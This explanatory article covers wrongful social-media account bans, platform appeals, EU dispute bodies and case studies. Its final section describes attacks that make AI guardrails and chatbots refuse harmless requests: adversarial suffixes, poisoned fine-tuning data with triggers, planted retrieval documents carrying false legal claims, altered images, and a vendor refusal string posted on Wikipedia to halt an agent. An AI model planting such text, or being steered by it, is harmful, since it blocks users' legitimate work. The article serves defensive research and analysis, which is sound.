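Camille Hanson and her husband teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception, but never identified the post at fault, according to Notebookcheck. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, saying it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times, describes the refusal as automated.

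Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then disabled them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but regained access only after the Times intervened.

In September Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account, an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog. She could reach only chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She told CBC News that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. SmarterArticles recounts that she then paid US$14.99 for a subscription she believed included human support, but got another chatbot, which also closed her ticket.

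It is unclear whether Meta was wrong to ban Ault, because it told her only that her Facebook account didn't follow its rules. She suspects that someone tried to hack the account. A ban is more likely to have been a mistake if Meta restores the account after a reporter asks about it, though a company might also do that to avoid bad publicity. Reporters choose striking cases, so these stories show that appeals can fail badly but not how often they do.

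Meta told the Times that its older tools had issued the disputed bans. If so, those bans are not evidence that the new models judge accounts badly. But this does not explain why the owners' appeals failed.

Meta promised that people would decide appeals against bans. That is hard to reconcile with a case that closes within minutes, unless software rejects some appeals before they reach a person. A week's wait like Hanson's is at least compatible with human review. Meta could settle the question by stating in every refusal whether a person had examined the account.

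Part of the confusion comes from Meta's AI support assistant, which launched widely in March 2026. Meta says it usually responds in under five seconds and can reset passwords, explain why a post was removed, and explain how to appeal. Most people who gave feedback liked it. Someone who has lost an account needs a reviewer with the power to overturn the ban, though a chatbot may well be the best way to reset a password late at night.

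### Appeal rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users much stronger rights to appeal. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or account must give its reasons and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may use software to help decide the complaint but can't rely on it alone. Very small companies are exempt.

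Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. There are now eleven such bodies, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are free to users, and the platforms pay the costs whoever wins. The newest include Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September and handles account suspensions based on allegedly illegal content. A body normally has 90 days to decide. Platforms must engage with it in good faith but do not have to follow its decision.

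Most users who win do so at the internal stage. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested in the Act's first two years, or nearly 50 million. Kieran Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% from the largest platforms' own reports, for complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. This figure excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints and did not publish their outcomes.

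The outside bodies are growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), and 43,000 in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Its decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March. The knife shop would have a reasonable chance there, because the Centre overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, which typically cover weapons.

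Its chances would be much worse if Meta had closed the whole account. To review a suspension, the Centre needs the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible Facebook and Instagram cases. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can decide in the user's favour by default, but the user often still doesn't get the account back.

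Many victims of framing can't use the Centre because it does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. The Hungarian body has also rejected cases in which a suspension followed a hack, because it found no separate platform decision that the owner could challenge (Eder, Russo and colleagues, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*).

Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a certified dispute body in Berlin that tracks what platforms do with its decisions. In 2025 the outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but about 13% of Meta cases. Fewer than 7% of complainants against Meta got what they asked for. Dispute bodies have an interest in showing that they matter, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that the way platforms pay them rewards volume over quality. These incentives might make a body too generous to users,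 but they do not explain why TikTok acted on the recommendations so much more often than Meta.

The European Commission has put some pressure on the platforms over their complaint systems. Its preliminary findings could lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). The Commission has since accepted commitments from Meta to make internal complaints easier to use, which it announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

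### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The published reversal rates vary widely.

| Decisions | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| Internal complaints, first two years of the Act | About 30% |
| Internal complaints, largest platforms, second half of 2025 | 39.1% |
| Appeals Centre, all cases with content to review | 59% |
| Appeals Centre, account suspensions with content to review | 35% |
| User Rights, 2025 | 84.4% |

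The reversal rate is a poor substitute for an error rate because it covers only the decisions that somebody challenged, though Maynard calls it "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate".

Suppose a service removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%. Half of the wronged owners appeal, and so do 5% of the others. The service receives 500 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. If it decides them all correctly, its reversal rate is 53%. If it automatically rejects every appeal, its reversal rate is zero, but its error rate for removals is still 10%.

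Some of these figures also include cases that nobody reviewed. Of the Appeals Centre's 10,285 decisions, 72% went to the user by default. Counting those as reversals would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. User Rights' 84.4% probably includes many similar wins, since it decided 66% of its cases about restricted content without full information.

The 35% figure for suspensions has a different weakness. It comes from fewer than 150 cases in which the platform supplied the content, and platforms may be more willing to supply it when they have a strong case.

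To find its error rate, a service has to carefully review a random sample of all its penalties, whether or not anyone appealed. It should sample account bans and post removals separately, because a combined average dominated by removals could hide a serious problem with bans.

### What the owner should do

1. Save the evidence first. Take dated screenshots of the post, the notice, the account's status page and any login warnings, and keep the original file. Keep any threats or offers of paid restoration too, but don't pay, since the person offering help may have caused the ban.
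2. Identify the rule and the type of decision. A removed post, a ban for accumulated strikes and a ban for one grave violation need different answers. If the cause was a US copyright notice, the remedy is a counter-notice. If somebody broke into the account, report the hack through the service's recovery process as well as appealing.
3. Appeal once, with facts. The first appeal may be the only one, as Hanson discovered. The knife shop should say that the photograph shows a legal kitchen knife, name the exception in the rules that permits it, and ask the service to remove the strike. Opening a replacement account is risky, because Meta prohibits new accounts after a ban.
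4. Go to an outside body if the appeal fails. In the EU, the owner should choose one that covers both the platform and the rule. The Appeals Centre accepts suspensions from the previous six months. Elsewhere, the owner may have to try a regulator, a court or a journalist.

An owner whose account was hacked should put all the evidence of the hack into the internal appeal, because some outside bodies will refuse to hear the case.

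### What the service should do

When a user appeals, the service should pause the penalty until it decides the appeal. In the meantime, it can keep a dangerous post hidden and stop the account from publishing, but it should not delete anything, count the disputed strike or close linked accounts.

Someone who did not make the first decision should review the appeal, and should read the owner's explanation before seeing the earlier verdict. If the service uses a language model for this review, it should use a different model from the one that imposed the penalty, and a person should check any refusal that would permanently close an account.

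The service has to tell the account's owner which post broke which rule and whether software made the decision. The Oversight Board recommends that people be able to see their violations and appeals even after a ban, since an owner can't contest a violation listed only on a page she can no longer open.

If the appeal succeeds, the service should restore the post and remove the strike. Otherwise the shop gets its photograph back but remains one strike closer to a ban. When a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech, the Appeals Centre found no violation and recommended that TikTok restore the content and delete the strike, and TikTok did both. A service should also reconsider any later penalty that depended on the cancelled strike, and reopen any account it closed because of that strike.

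A history of suspensions overturned on appeal is a good reason to have a person check the next one before it takes effect. In an unverified comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Michael Marotta says that Meta suspended his Instagram account several times, reinstated it each time after finding no violation, and then permanently disabled it and a linked account.

### The cost of generous appeals

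Spammers can appeal too, and can use software to file thousands of appeals. Even a system that rejects 95% of spammers can restore more of them than innocent people. Suppose a service bans 10,000 accounts, of which 9,500 belong to spammers and 500 to innocent people. If everyone appeals, and reviewers restore 5% of the spammers and 90% of the innocent people, the service brings back 475 spammers and 450 innocent people.

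The service can improve this by reserving full review for accounts with at least a year of ordinary activity. If 5% of the spammers and 80% of the innocent owners qualify, it restores about 24 spammers and 360 innocent people. The 100 innocent owners who don't qualify would need a simpler route, perhaps after confirming a phone number. Spammers could respond by using old accounts, so account age alone should not be enough to qualify.

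Wrongly restoring a spammer's account also usually does less harm than wrongly rejecting an innocent owner's appeal. The service can ban the spammer again the next day, but Ault can't recreate 20 years of photographs and contacts. This does not apply to an account suspended for threatening to kill a journalist, which should stay offline throughout the appeal even if an owner who later proves innocent has to wait longer.

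Attackers can also abuse account support. In May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. A service should therefore decide who owns an account separately from whether the account broke a rule. It can reconsider a ban for anyone who appeals, but should hand over control of the account only after a much stricter check.

Giving detailed reasons for a penalty could help offenders avoid detection next time. A platform can limit this by naming the post and the rule but not the signals its software used. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and the penalty for frequent unfounded notices also applies to unfounded appeals.

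Human review would also cost less than one might expect from the number of complaints. At one minute each, the 165 million complaints from the Act's first two years would take 2.75 million hours, or about 700 people working full time for two years across all the platforms in the EU. At five minutes each, they would take about 3,400 people. The expense would be substantial, and easier appeals would increase it by attracting more complaints, but the largest platforms could afford it. They could also reduce the cost by letting software grant appeals against obvious mistakes and sending only the appeals it would reject to human reviewers.

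## Telling an attack from an ordinary moderation error

When a platform removes five of a shop's photographs in a week, someone may be targeting the shop, or the classifier may often misjudge what it sells. The owner usually can't tell which, because the removal notice includes the rule but seldom shows whether anyone complained, let alone who or how often.

Even the service, which has better records, may not know whether an attack or an error was responsible. Meta replaced its first explanation for the No Kings suspension within a day. The chat service Discord took about two months to notice a bug that was banning innocent people. Both sides also have reasons to prefer one explanation. For a company, an error is less embarrassing than a weakness that attackers can exploit, and much less so than political bias. Someone who has lost an account would rather blame sabotage than admit to breaking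 a rule.

A wrongful removal can happen because an outsider induced it, software or a reviewer made a mistake, or somebody at the company wanted it. These causes can overlap. For example, the hacker who got Call of Duty players banned exploited a flaw in the software.

Suspicious timing is fairly weak evidence of an attack, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose, using invented rates, that a service mistakenly suspends 1 in 7,000 large accounts on an ordinary day, and that on the day of a big protest attackers get 1 in 2,000 protest accounts suspended. If mistakes stay at their ordinary rate, the chance that attackers caused a given protest account's suspension that day is 78%. But protest accounts are also unusually busy that day, and sudden activity can set off automated systems. If that makes mistakes ten times as likely, the chance of an attack falls to 26%. The same problem affects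 elections, product launches and other events that attract both attackers and heavy traffic.

### A diagnostic procedure

Someone with access to the service's records can usually find the cause by working through five steps.

1. Find out what triggered the decision. It could be a user report, a legal notice, a classifier, a match with a stored fingerprint or a security alarm. If nobody complained, mass reporting was not the cause, though someone could still have planted the material or built a file to be misread.
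2. Compare the times of the reports with the time of the decision. Reports that arrived afterwards can't have caused it. A burst beforehand is suspicious only if it is large for the number of people who saw the post.
3. Check how the reporters are linked. Shared devices, accounts created on the same day and a history of jointly reporting posts that reviewers later cleared all suggest an organised group.
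4. Look for similar accounts that lost posts at the same time. A bug should hit accounts that share a technical feature, including many with no enemies. An attack should hit accounts that share an enemy, even if they post quite different things.
5. Give the post to new reviewers who don't know whose it is, how many people reported it or what the first reviewer decided. The service should mix it with other posts so that they can't guess. If they find a violation, the removal was probably correct, though someone may have planted the post or singled out its owner.

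The service can test whether a campaign caused the removal by rerunning the case without the reports. If its software would have found and removed the post anyway, the campaign did not cause the removal.

The owner can't do most of this, but can often start the fourth step by asking around, as Discord's users did in July 2026.

### Discord's wrongful bans

Discord users noticed that people were losing their accounts after posting pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One said Discord had accused him of posting child sexual abuse material when he had posted a Minecraft screenshot, according to *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026).

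Discord then explained what had happened in a statement, which donn reposted on the forum Tildes in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. Its software compares uploads with known harmful material, and a staff member reviews each match. The software should have paused the person's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account. When staff cleared the account, the same bug kept the ban in place. This happened to around 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and to about 200 more over one weekend.

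Only the 200 had posted grids. Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, said in an apology quoted by GMX that the rest had posted "other benign images". That probably explains why the bug went unnoticed for so long, since users could spot a pattern in a weekend of bans for chessboard images but not in thousands of unrelated pictures.

There is no evidence of an attack, and two of the five steps point strongly to an error. The bans hit thousands of people with no apparent common enemy, and Discord's reviewers had already found the pictures harmless. Discord says it has restored everyone, but a note that X users added to Discord's post disputes this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

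The bug explains why a false match led to a ban, but not why chessboards matched known harmful material. Discord could check its match log to see which stored fingerprints the pictures matched and when each was added to the list. If all the pictures matched a single recent entry, someone should find out who submitted it, because a bad entry could be an accident or the result of tampering. If they matched many old entries, the matching threshold was probably too loose.

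Discord could have caught the bug on its first day by counting the accounts that were still banned after staff had cleared them. That number should always be close to zero, but it grew by an average of more than a hundred a day.

### The No Kings suspension

The No Kings account went down at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October, during a day of action to encourage early voting. The page reappeared at 3:03, but administrators could not use it until 5:41, according to an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the No Kings Coalition (2026). The group therefore lost its main means of reaching supporters for more than four hours.

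Meta's first explanation was that the account had been unusually active. The coalition disputed this, and Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours. The next day, Meta blamed an AI tool, Anthropic's Claude, which had been reading Instagram pages at about four times the normal rate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

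Meta admits that the suspension was wrong, so a blind review would add little. The cause is still disputed, but it was most likely an error like the one in the case of Joe Thomas, whose business pages Meta disabled after mistaking its own AI agent for a hacker. Meta's second explanation resembles that case. Although the change of story looks bad, a company that was hiding something would have had little reason to replace a vague excuse with a detailed one that its own logs could disprove.

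The coalition's letter does not mention a Claude tool, so it doesn't establish whether the coalition used one. The suspension was an accident if a volunteer had connected the tool to the account, but it could have been an attack if an intruder had. Meta's security log should show which device and login made the requests.

The coalition also says that posts tagged #NoKings stopped loading on Instagram's desktop site for part of that afternoon. This allegation fits Meta's explanation least well, because an alarm about one account would not obviously hide other people's posts. The problem may have been a separate fault or a side effect of the coalition's own page disappearing. Logs from Instagram's hashtag search would be enough to determine the cause.

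Others suspect political pressure. Legum lists several recent "errors" that affected critics of President Trump, including Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by his son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Because the list includes only critics, it can't show that Meta makes more mistakes with critics than with others. Five Democratic senators asked Meta whether it had discussed the protests with the administration, but, as Prokerala's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) notes, their letter doesn't establish that the administration was involved. CREW (2026), a US watchdog group, has requested government records that might show such contact.

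Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Urges Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* lists the most useful questions, which came from 14 state attorneys general. They asked when Meta learned of the suspension, whether people took part in imposing or lifting it, and which other legitimate election-related accounts Meta had suspended. A complete answer to the last question would provide the comparison that Legum's list lacks. The attorneys general and the senators both set a deadline of 29 October, but Meta does not appear to have published a reply to either letter.

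Meta also says an automated review found the mistake about an hour after the suspension, while the coalition says Meta acted only after a public backlash. The log would show whether the review started automatically or because an employee intervened. If an employee had to intervene, a less famous group might not get the same help and could lose its account instead of being suspended for a few hours.

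### Lula's complaint against Meta

On 10 October President Lula's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It said Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also pointed out that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president", Wallace reports. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta employees admitted that Lula's accounts faced tighter limits than his opponent's.

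On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Lula won the runoff ten days later. On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais for missing deadlines and supplying incomplete and opaque information (Maia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*). The decision was unanimous (Emerenciano, 2026, *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais*).

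The judge in charge of the case found that Meta had not guaranteed equal treatment of the two campaigns, according to O Dia's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões nas eleições* (2026). He rejected a further penalty for disrespect towards the court, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*. Macia describes the fine as equivalent to nine days of non-compliance. (Nine days at the original rate would come to only 4.5 million reais, so the court presumably used a higher rate for some of them.)

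It is therefore well established that Meta restricted Lula's accounts and did not properly explain why to the court. A fine for late and incomplete answers does not show that anyone at Meta meant to harm his campaign. It also does not suggest that Bolsonaro's supporters caused the restrictions with false reports, which the campaign did not allege.

Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined Meta's claim of technical faults. But the campaigns used different words, bought different advertisements and attracted different audiences, so a neutral fault could easily have affected them differently. The difference in errors would be strong evidence if both campaigns had posted the same things. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

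It would help most to have a complete log of restrictions on both campaigns' accounts, with the trigger, time and software version for each, and a test in which Meta swaps the candidates' names in the same posts and runs both versions through its systems. Outsiders could have tried the same test on the translation. The comment's word for "prisoner", "presidiário", looks a lot like "president", so the software might make the same mistake about either man. If it had correctly called Lula a future prisoner but still called Bolsonaro a future president, the campaign would have had a much stronger argument.

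### Ethiopian creators and TikTok

Adonay Berhane has 5.4 million followers on TikTok, more than any other Ethiopian creator. In March 2026 he posted what he said might be his last video, after TikTok removed many of his posts. He said he had only been speaking calmly about life, growth and healing. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, reports that many Ethiopian creators have had similar experiences and blame mass reporting, often by rivals. Some believe that people can buy account takedowns. Sugebo acknowledges that these allegations need verification.

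TikTok replied that it acts on violations, "not the number of reports we have received", and that the article offered only anecdotal opinions about mass-reporting services. BHRRC's *Ethiopia* quotes the reply. (BHRRC, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, puts such allegations to companies.)

The evidence is anecdotal, as TikTok says, but TikTok has the reports. In the passage BHRRC quotes, TikTok describes its general practice and gives no figures for Berhane or the other creators. TikTok also says it reviews a video when users report it, so repeated reports could matter even if TikTok never counts them.

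Sugebo's article also contains an explanation that doesn't involve attackers. Moderation software has been trained on much less text in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo than in English, so it may misclassify harmless videos in those languages. Creators who have rivals would naturally suspect them when videos were removed without explanation. Both explanations can be true, since an attacker would benefit from reporting people who post in a language that the software handles badly.

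Without TikTok's help, outsiders could test whether the removals were wrong. Creators often keep their original videos, so a research group could collect a few hundred that TikTok removed, mix them with videos that stayed up, and ask Amharic-speaking reviewers to apply TikTok's rules without knowing which were which. Researchers could find out why videos were wrongly removed only if TikTok disclosed what triggered each removal and how many reports came before it. If wrongful removals were just as common among creators whom hardly anyone had reported, poor language skills would be a better explanation than an attack.

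### What outsiders can learn from public data

Transparency reports give totals, such as the number of user reports in each category and the share that led to action. These totals can show which accusations usually fail, but transparency reports rarely show how user reports are spread among targets. A total of a million could mean one report about each of a million people or a thousand about each of a thousand people.

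Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms other than the smallest must send the EU's Transparency Database a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose on users in the EU. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it, whether a notice led to the decision and whether software made it. Researchers can use these entries to compare platforms or look for sudden changes. If a platform's suspensions under one rule triple overnight, a bug or a new policy is more likely than thousands of separate attacks.

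Smaller problems don't show up in the totals. If a platform suspends about 10,000 accounts a day, and the number typically varies by 500, a bug like Discord's, which wrongly banned somewhat over a hundred people a day, would not stand out.

The database leaves out the post, the account name, the number of reports, any link between the people who sent them, and whether the platform later reversed the decision. An entry that mentions a notice could refer to one honest complaint or a thousand false ones. Outsiders therefore can't carry out the second and third steps of the procedure, which best distinguish a campaign from an error. Even a more detailed database wouldn't help much with the other three cases, because they concern users in Ethiopia, the United States and Brazil.

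In the EU, a platform's statement to an owner must say, where relevant, whether the platform acted on a notice or on its own initiative. This partly completes the first step. But the duty refers to notices about illegal content, so a platform may describe an ordinary user report differently.

Meta does not publish the list of restrictions it can place on Instagram accounts before disabling them, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*.

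Test accounts are better at finding errors than attacks. Researchers can post the same harmless sentence in English and Amharic, or a photograph of a chessboard, and see whether the service removes it. If a post disappears when nobody has reported it, reports didn't cause the removal. But a new account with no followers may get different treatment from one with five million, and a service that detects the test may ban all the accounts. Researchers would also need about 2,300 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful removals from 1% to 2%, and a university would struggle to publish that many from convincing accounts.

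Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. Anonymised histories of reports and moderation decisions would give them the most direct way to study mass reporting from outside the platforms.

### What an auditor should ask for

To check whether heavily reported accounts suffer more wrongful removals, the auditor should match each of the accounts with the most reports per view to a rarely reported account of similar size, age, language and subject. Blind reviewers then recheck a random sample of both groups' posts, including removed ones.

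The auditor needs the share of *innocent posts* that the service removed, because the share of removals that were wrong can hide the problem:

| | Heavily reported | Matched accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 400 | 100 |
| Violating posts removed | 1,600 | 400 |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of innocent posts removed | 0.4% | 0.1% |

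In this example, the service is four times as likely to remove an innocent post if its owner is heavily reported. Comparing only the share of removals that are wrong would hide this difference, because that share is one in five for both groups. The reports may not be the cause, since people might report accounts whose posts are also harder to judge. An experiment is the best way to find out.

An auditor can stage false reports to test how report volume affects moderation. The service and the account owners must both agree to the test, which would otherwise be an attack. A platform can simulate the effect, but the auditor should also send reports through the live service, randomly assigning each innocent post zero, one or fifty. Some of the fifty should come from old accounts with good records, because capable attackers would use those. Another group of posts could receive the same number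 of reports, but with several different accusations.

A live test also covers the queue and the appeals process. The moderators who handle the reports should not know about the test, but a small team should, so that it can cancel any strikes, keep the wrong decisions out of the training data and stop the test if it starts to delay real cases. The auditor should not send false reports of child abuse or threats to life through the live system, since they could delay help for someone in danger. The published results should give the removal rates but not the wording or the combination of accusations that worked best.

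The service should measure time to restoration from the first restriction until the owner regains full control. For No Kings, that was about 250 minutes, although the page was back after 93. The auditor should also ask for the slowest cases and those the service never restored, because the median can hide them. If a service restores 90 of 100 wrongly banned accounts within a day and never restores the other ten, its median is still under a day.

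If a high share of the owners who got their accounts back did so only after a journalist, a politician or an employee intervened, the ordinary appeals process probably doesn't work.

A service that can't reconstruct its moderation decisions has no good basis for telling a user that nobody attacked her. To test this, an auditor should ask the service for the trigger, the times of any reports, the software version and every later decision for a random sample of removals, and count how often it can't produce them. The sample should include accounts that reviewers cleared, to check that the penalties really ended.

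## Making AI guardrail models block harmless requests

The knife shop's competitor may be able to hurt the shop without getting a platform to remove anything. If shoppers ask an AI assistant to compare kitchen knives, he could post a review on the shop's page with text that makes the assistant's guardrail model treat the page as dangerous. The assistant would then stop or move on to another shop, and neither the shopper nor the shop would know why.

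### Where the guardrail sits

A chatbot's guardrail model usually checks the user's message before the chatbot answers it, and may also check the answer before the user sees it. AI agents, which carry out tasks by clicking links, running code or sending messages, need more frequent checks. Before each action, the guardrail reads the proposed action along with the user's request and whatever web pages, files and messages the agent has collected, then allows or blocks it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now use language models in this way to approve actions automatically.

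Most chatbots are also trained to refuse some requests themselves. A chatbot's refusal looks much the same to the user as a block by a separate guardrail, and an attacker can cause either, so the experiments below cover both.

Like a platform's classifier, a guardrail reads text that strangers wrote and can block someone else's work because of it. But an attacker who targets a guardrail doesn't need a crowd of false reporters, or even an account with the service. One planted text can affect everyone whose agent reads it. The block takes effect immediately, often with no human reviewer to overrule it. The text also usually stays in the agent's record of the task, so the guardrail may read it again before every later action.

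### Short pieces of inserted text

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how easily an attacker could make safety systems reject harmless requests. The requests were general questions, programming exercises, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. In two of the four scenarios, the attacker adds text to the victim's requests. He either has a copy of the safety model to experiment on or can only send it queries. In the other two, he corrupts the examples a developer uses to fine-tune a model (train it further), with or without a trigger phrase that switches on the false refusals.

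They mainly targeted Llama Guard, a family of open guardrail models from Meta. Using a copy of Llama Guard 3, they found text of about 40 characters that made the model block 98.8% of harmless requests when added to the end. Text of about 30 characters made only of ordinary English words still got 97.4% blocked. Excluding a list of toxic words from the added text made it longer but no less effective.

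Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable to the attack than older ones. Averaged over the attack's seven variants, the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 76% with the first Llama Guard to 93% with the third. A developer who measured only how many harmful requests each version missed would not have noticed this increase.

OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted the attack much better. Text created for Llama Guard 3 made it refuse only 0.7% of harmless requests, and text created by querying GPT-4o itself raised that to at most 15.5%, compared with 52.7% for the older GPT-3.5. The researchers credit step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4o is not usually classed as a reasoning model and may instead have been better at recognising nonsense. A stronger attack might exceed 15.5%, but it needs a copy of the model, so nobody outside OpenAI could run it.

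Corrupting the fine-tuning data produced a similar gap. Ten bad examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests, and twenty examples with a trigger phrase raised this to 77.8%. The figures for GPT-4o were 2.3% and 12.5%. Unlike someone who poisons a platform's classifier with false reports, this attacker has to tamper with the fine-tuning data directly, perhaps as an employee or by publishing a dataset that others download.

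Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences. One makes random changes to each request before checking it, and the other adds protective text to counteract the attacker's. Both made the attack less successful. At their worst, however, the defences were worse for users than an occasional attack, because they left the safety model catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of ordinary ones.

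The least realistic part of the experiment is how the text gets into the victim's requests. The researchers suggest that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the victim's software or trick her into installing a malicious template, but someone who can edit files on her computer can do much worse than block her chatbot. An attacker could more easily plant the text in a web page or shared file that an AI agent reads.

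### Documents that stop a chatbot from answering

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and pass the most relevant few to a language model, which bases its answer on them. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that one added document could stop such a chatbot from answering a particular question. They suggest that a business owner might use this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, someone with a criminal record might use it to hide that record, and an employee might use it to suppress customers' complaints about him.

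A refusal caused by an attack is also harder to spot than a wrong answer, because it contains nothing to fact-check and chatbots often refuse harmless questions even without an attack. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question set off its filter for sexually explicit content.

The documents blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions they targeted, depending on the model and the set of questions. A document made for one model blocked at most 19% of questions on another, so the attacker needed repeated access to the target system. Models with higher scores on a standard safety test tended to be easier to attack, which makes sense because the attack exploits their caution.

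Those models are now old. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from late 2025. Shafran and colleagues' method blocked only 20% to 25% of GPT-5.2's answers. A cruder method, which plants an explicit malicious instruction, blocked at most 6%.

Li and colleagues had far more success with documents that gave the model a plausible but false reason to think that an innocent question was off limits, such as a court order protecting someone's identity. These documents contained no nonsense or instructions. GPT-5.2 then failed to answer 69% to 95% of the questions, depending on the set. The attack also worked on the eight other models they tested, with success rates between 46% and 86%.

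The new documents also worked well against models other than the ones used to make them. Those made with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, blocked 83% of GPT-5.2's answers on one set of questions. Li and colleagues think this is because AI companies train their models to refuse similar things. If so, using a secret or unusual model protects much less against a persuasive lie than against nonsense text.

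A filter that looks for planted instructions cut the success rate of the older method from Shafran and colleagues to between 5% and 7% on GPT-5.2, but the new attack still succeeded 68% to 76% of the time. Its fake documents contain no instructions for the filter to find, and a model that treated them as true would have some reason to refuse.

The attacker still has to guess the question and get his document into the collection. Each document targets one question, so the attack is better suited to hiding a particular fact than to shutting down a whole service. Li and colleagues also counted any failure to answer as a successful attack, so their figures include replies such as "I don't know" as well as safety refusals.

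### Altered images

*Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial motive for attacking a chatbot that accepts pictures. An AI company could post slightly altered photographs online so that a competitor's chatbot would refuse to answer questions about them, while the company's own chatbot would answer normally. In the experiments, the open model LLaVA-1.5 refused more than 88% of harmless questions about altered pictures from one collection. Adding random noise to each picture weakened the attack but cut the model's accuracy on ordinary questions from 92% to about 80%.

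Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked guardrail models directly in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They altered everyday photographs of streets, rooms and common objects, and paired each with requests a real user might make, such as for help with editing. Four open guardrail models wrongly flagged 76% to 86% of these requests in one set of photographs. In a test with weaker alterations, compressing or blurring the pictures only cut the attack's success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

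The researchers could also choose the category of the false flag. About 80% of the altered photographs made Llama Guard 3 Vision flag the category they had chosen, whether that was violent crime or sex crimes. A false flag for a sex crime could do much more harm than an unexplained refusal if the service keeps a record of it.

Shi and colleagues needed a full copy of each guardrail to make pictures that fooled it. Pictures made for one model fooled the others less than 4% of the time, so a service with a private guardrail is much safer from this attack than one that uses an open model unchanged.

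### Official test strings

Attackers can sometimes block harmless requests with a string of characters that a model's developer created for testing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made its Claude models refuse, so they could test how their software handled refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post, compares the string to the harmless file that people use to check whether antivirus software is working.

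The post describes one of the few documented attacks outside a laboratory. Somebody pasted the string onto the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent, and the agent's session stopped every time it fetched the page. The attacker needed only the ability to edit Wikipedia. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes the offending text or starts a new conversation. A single line on a web page can therefore stop all of the agent's later work, including tasks unrelated to the page.

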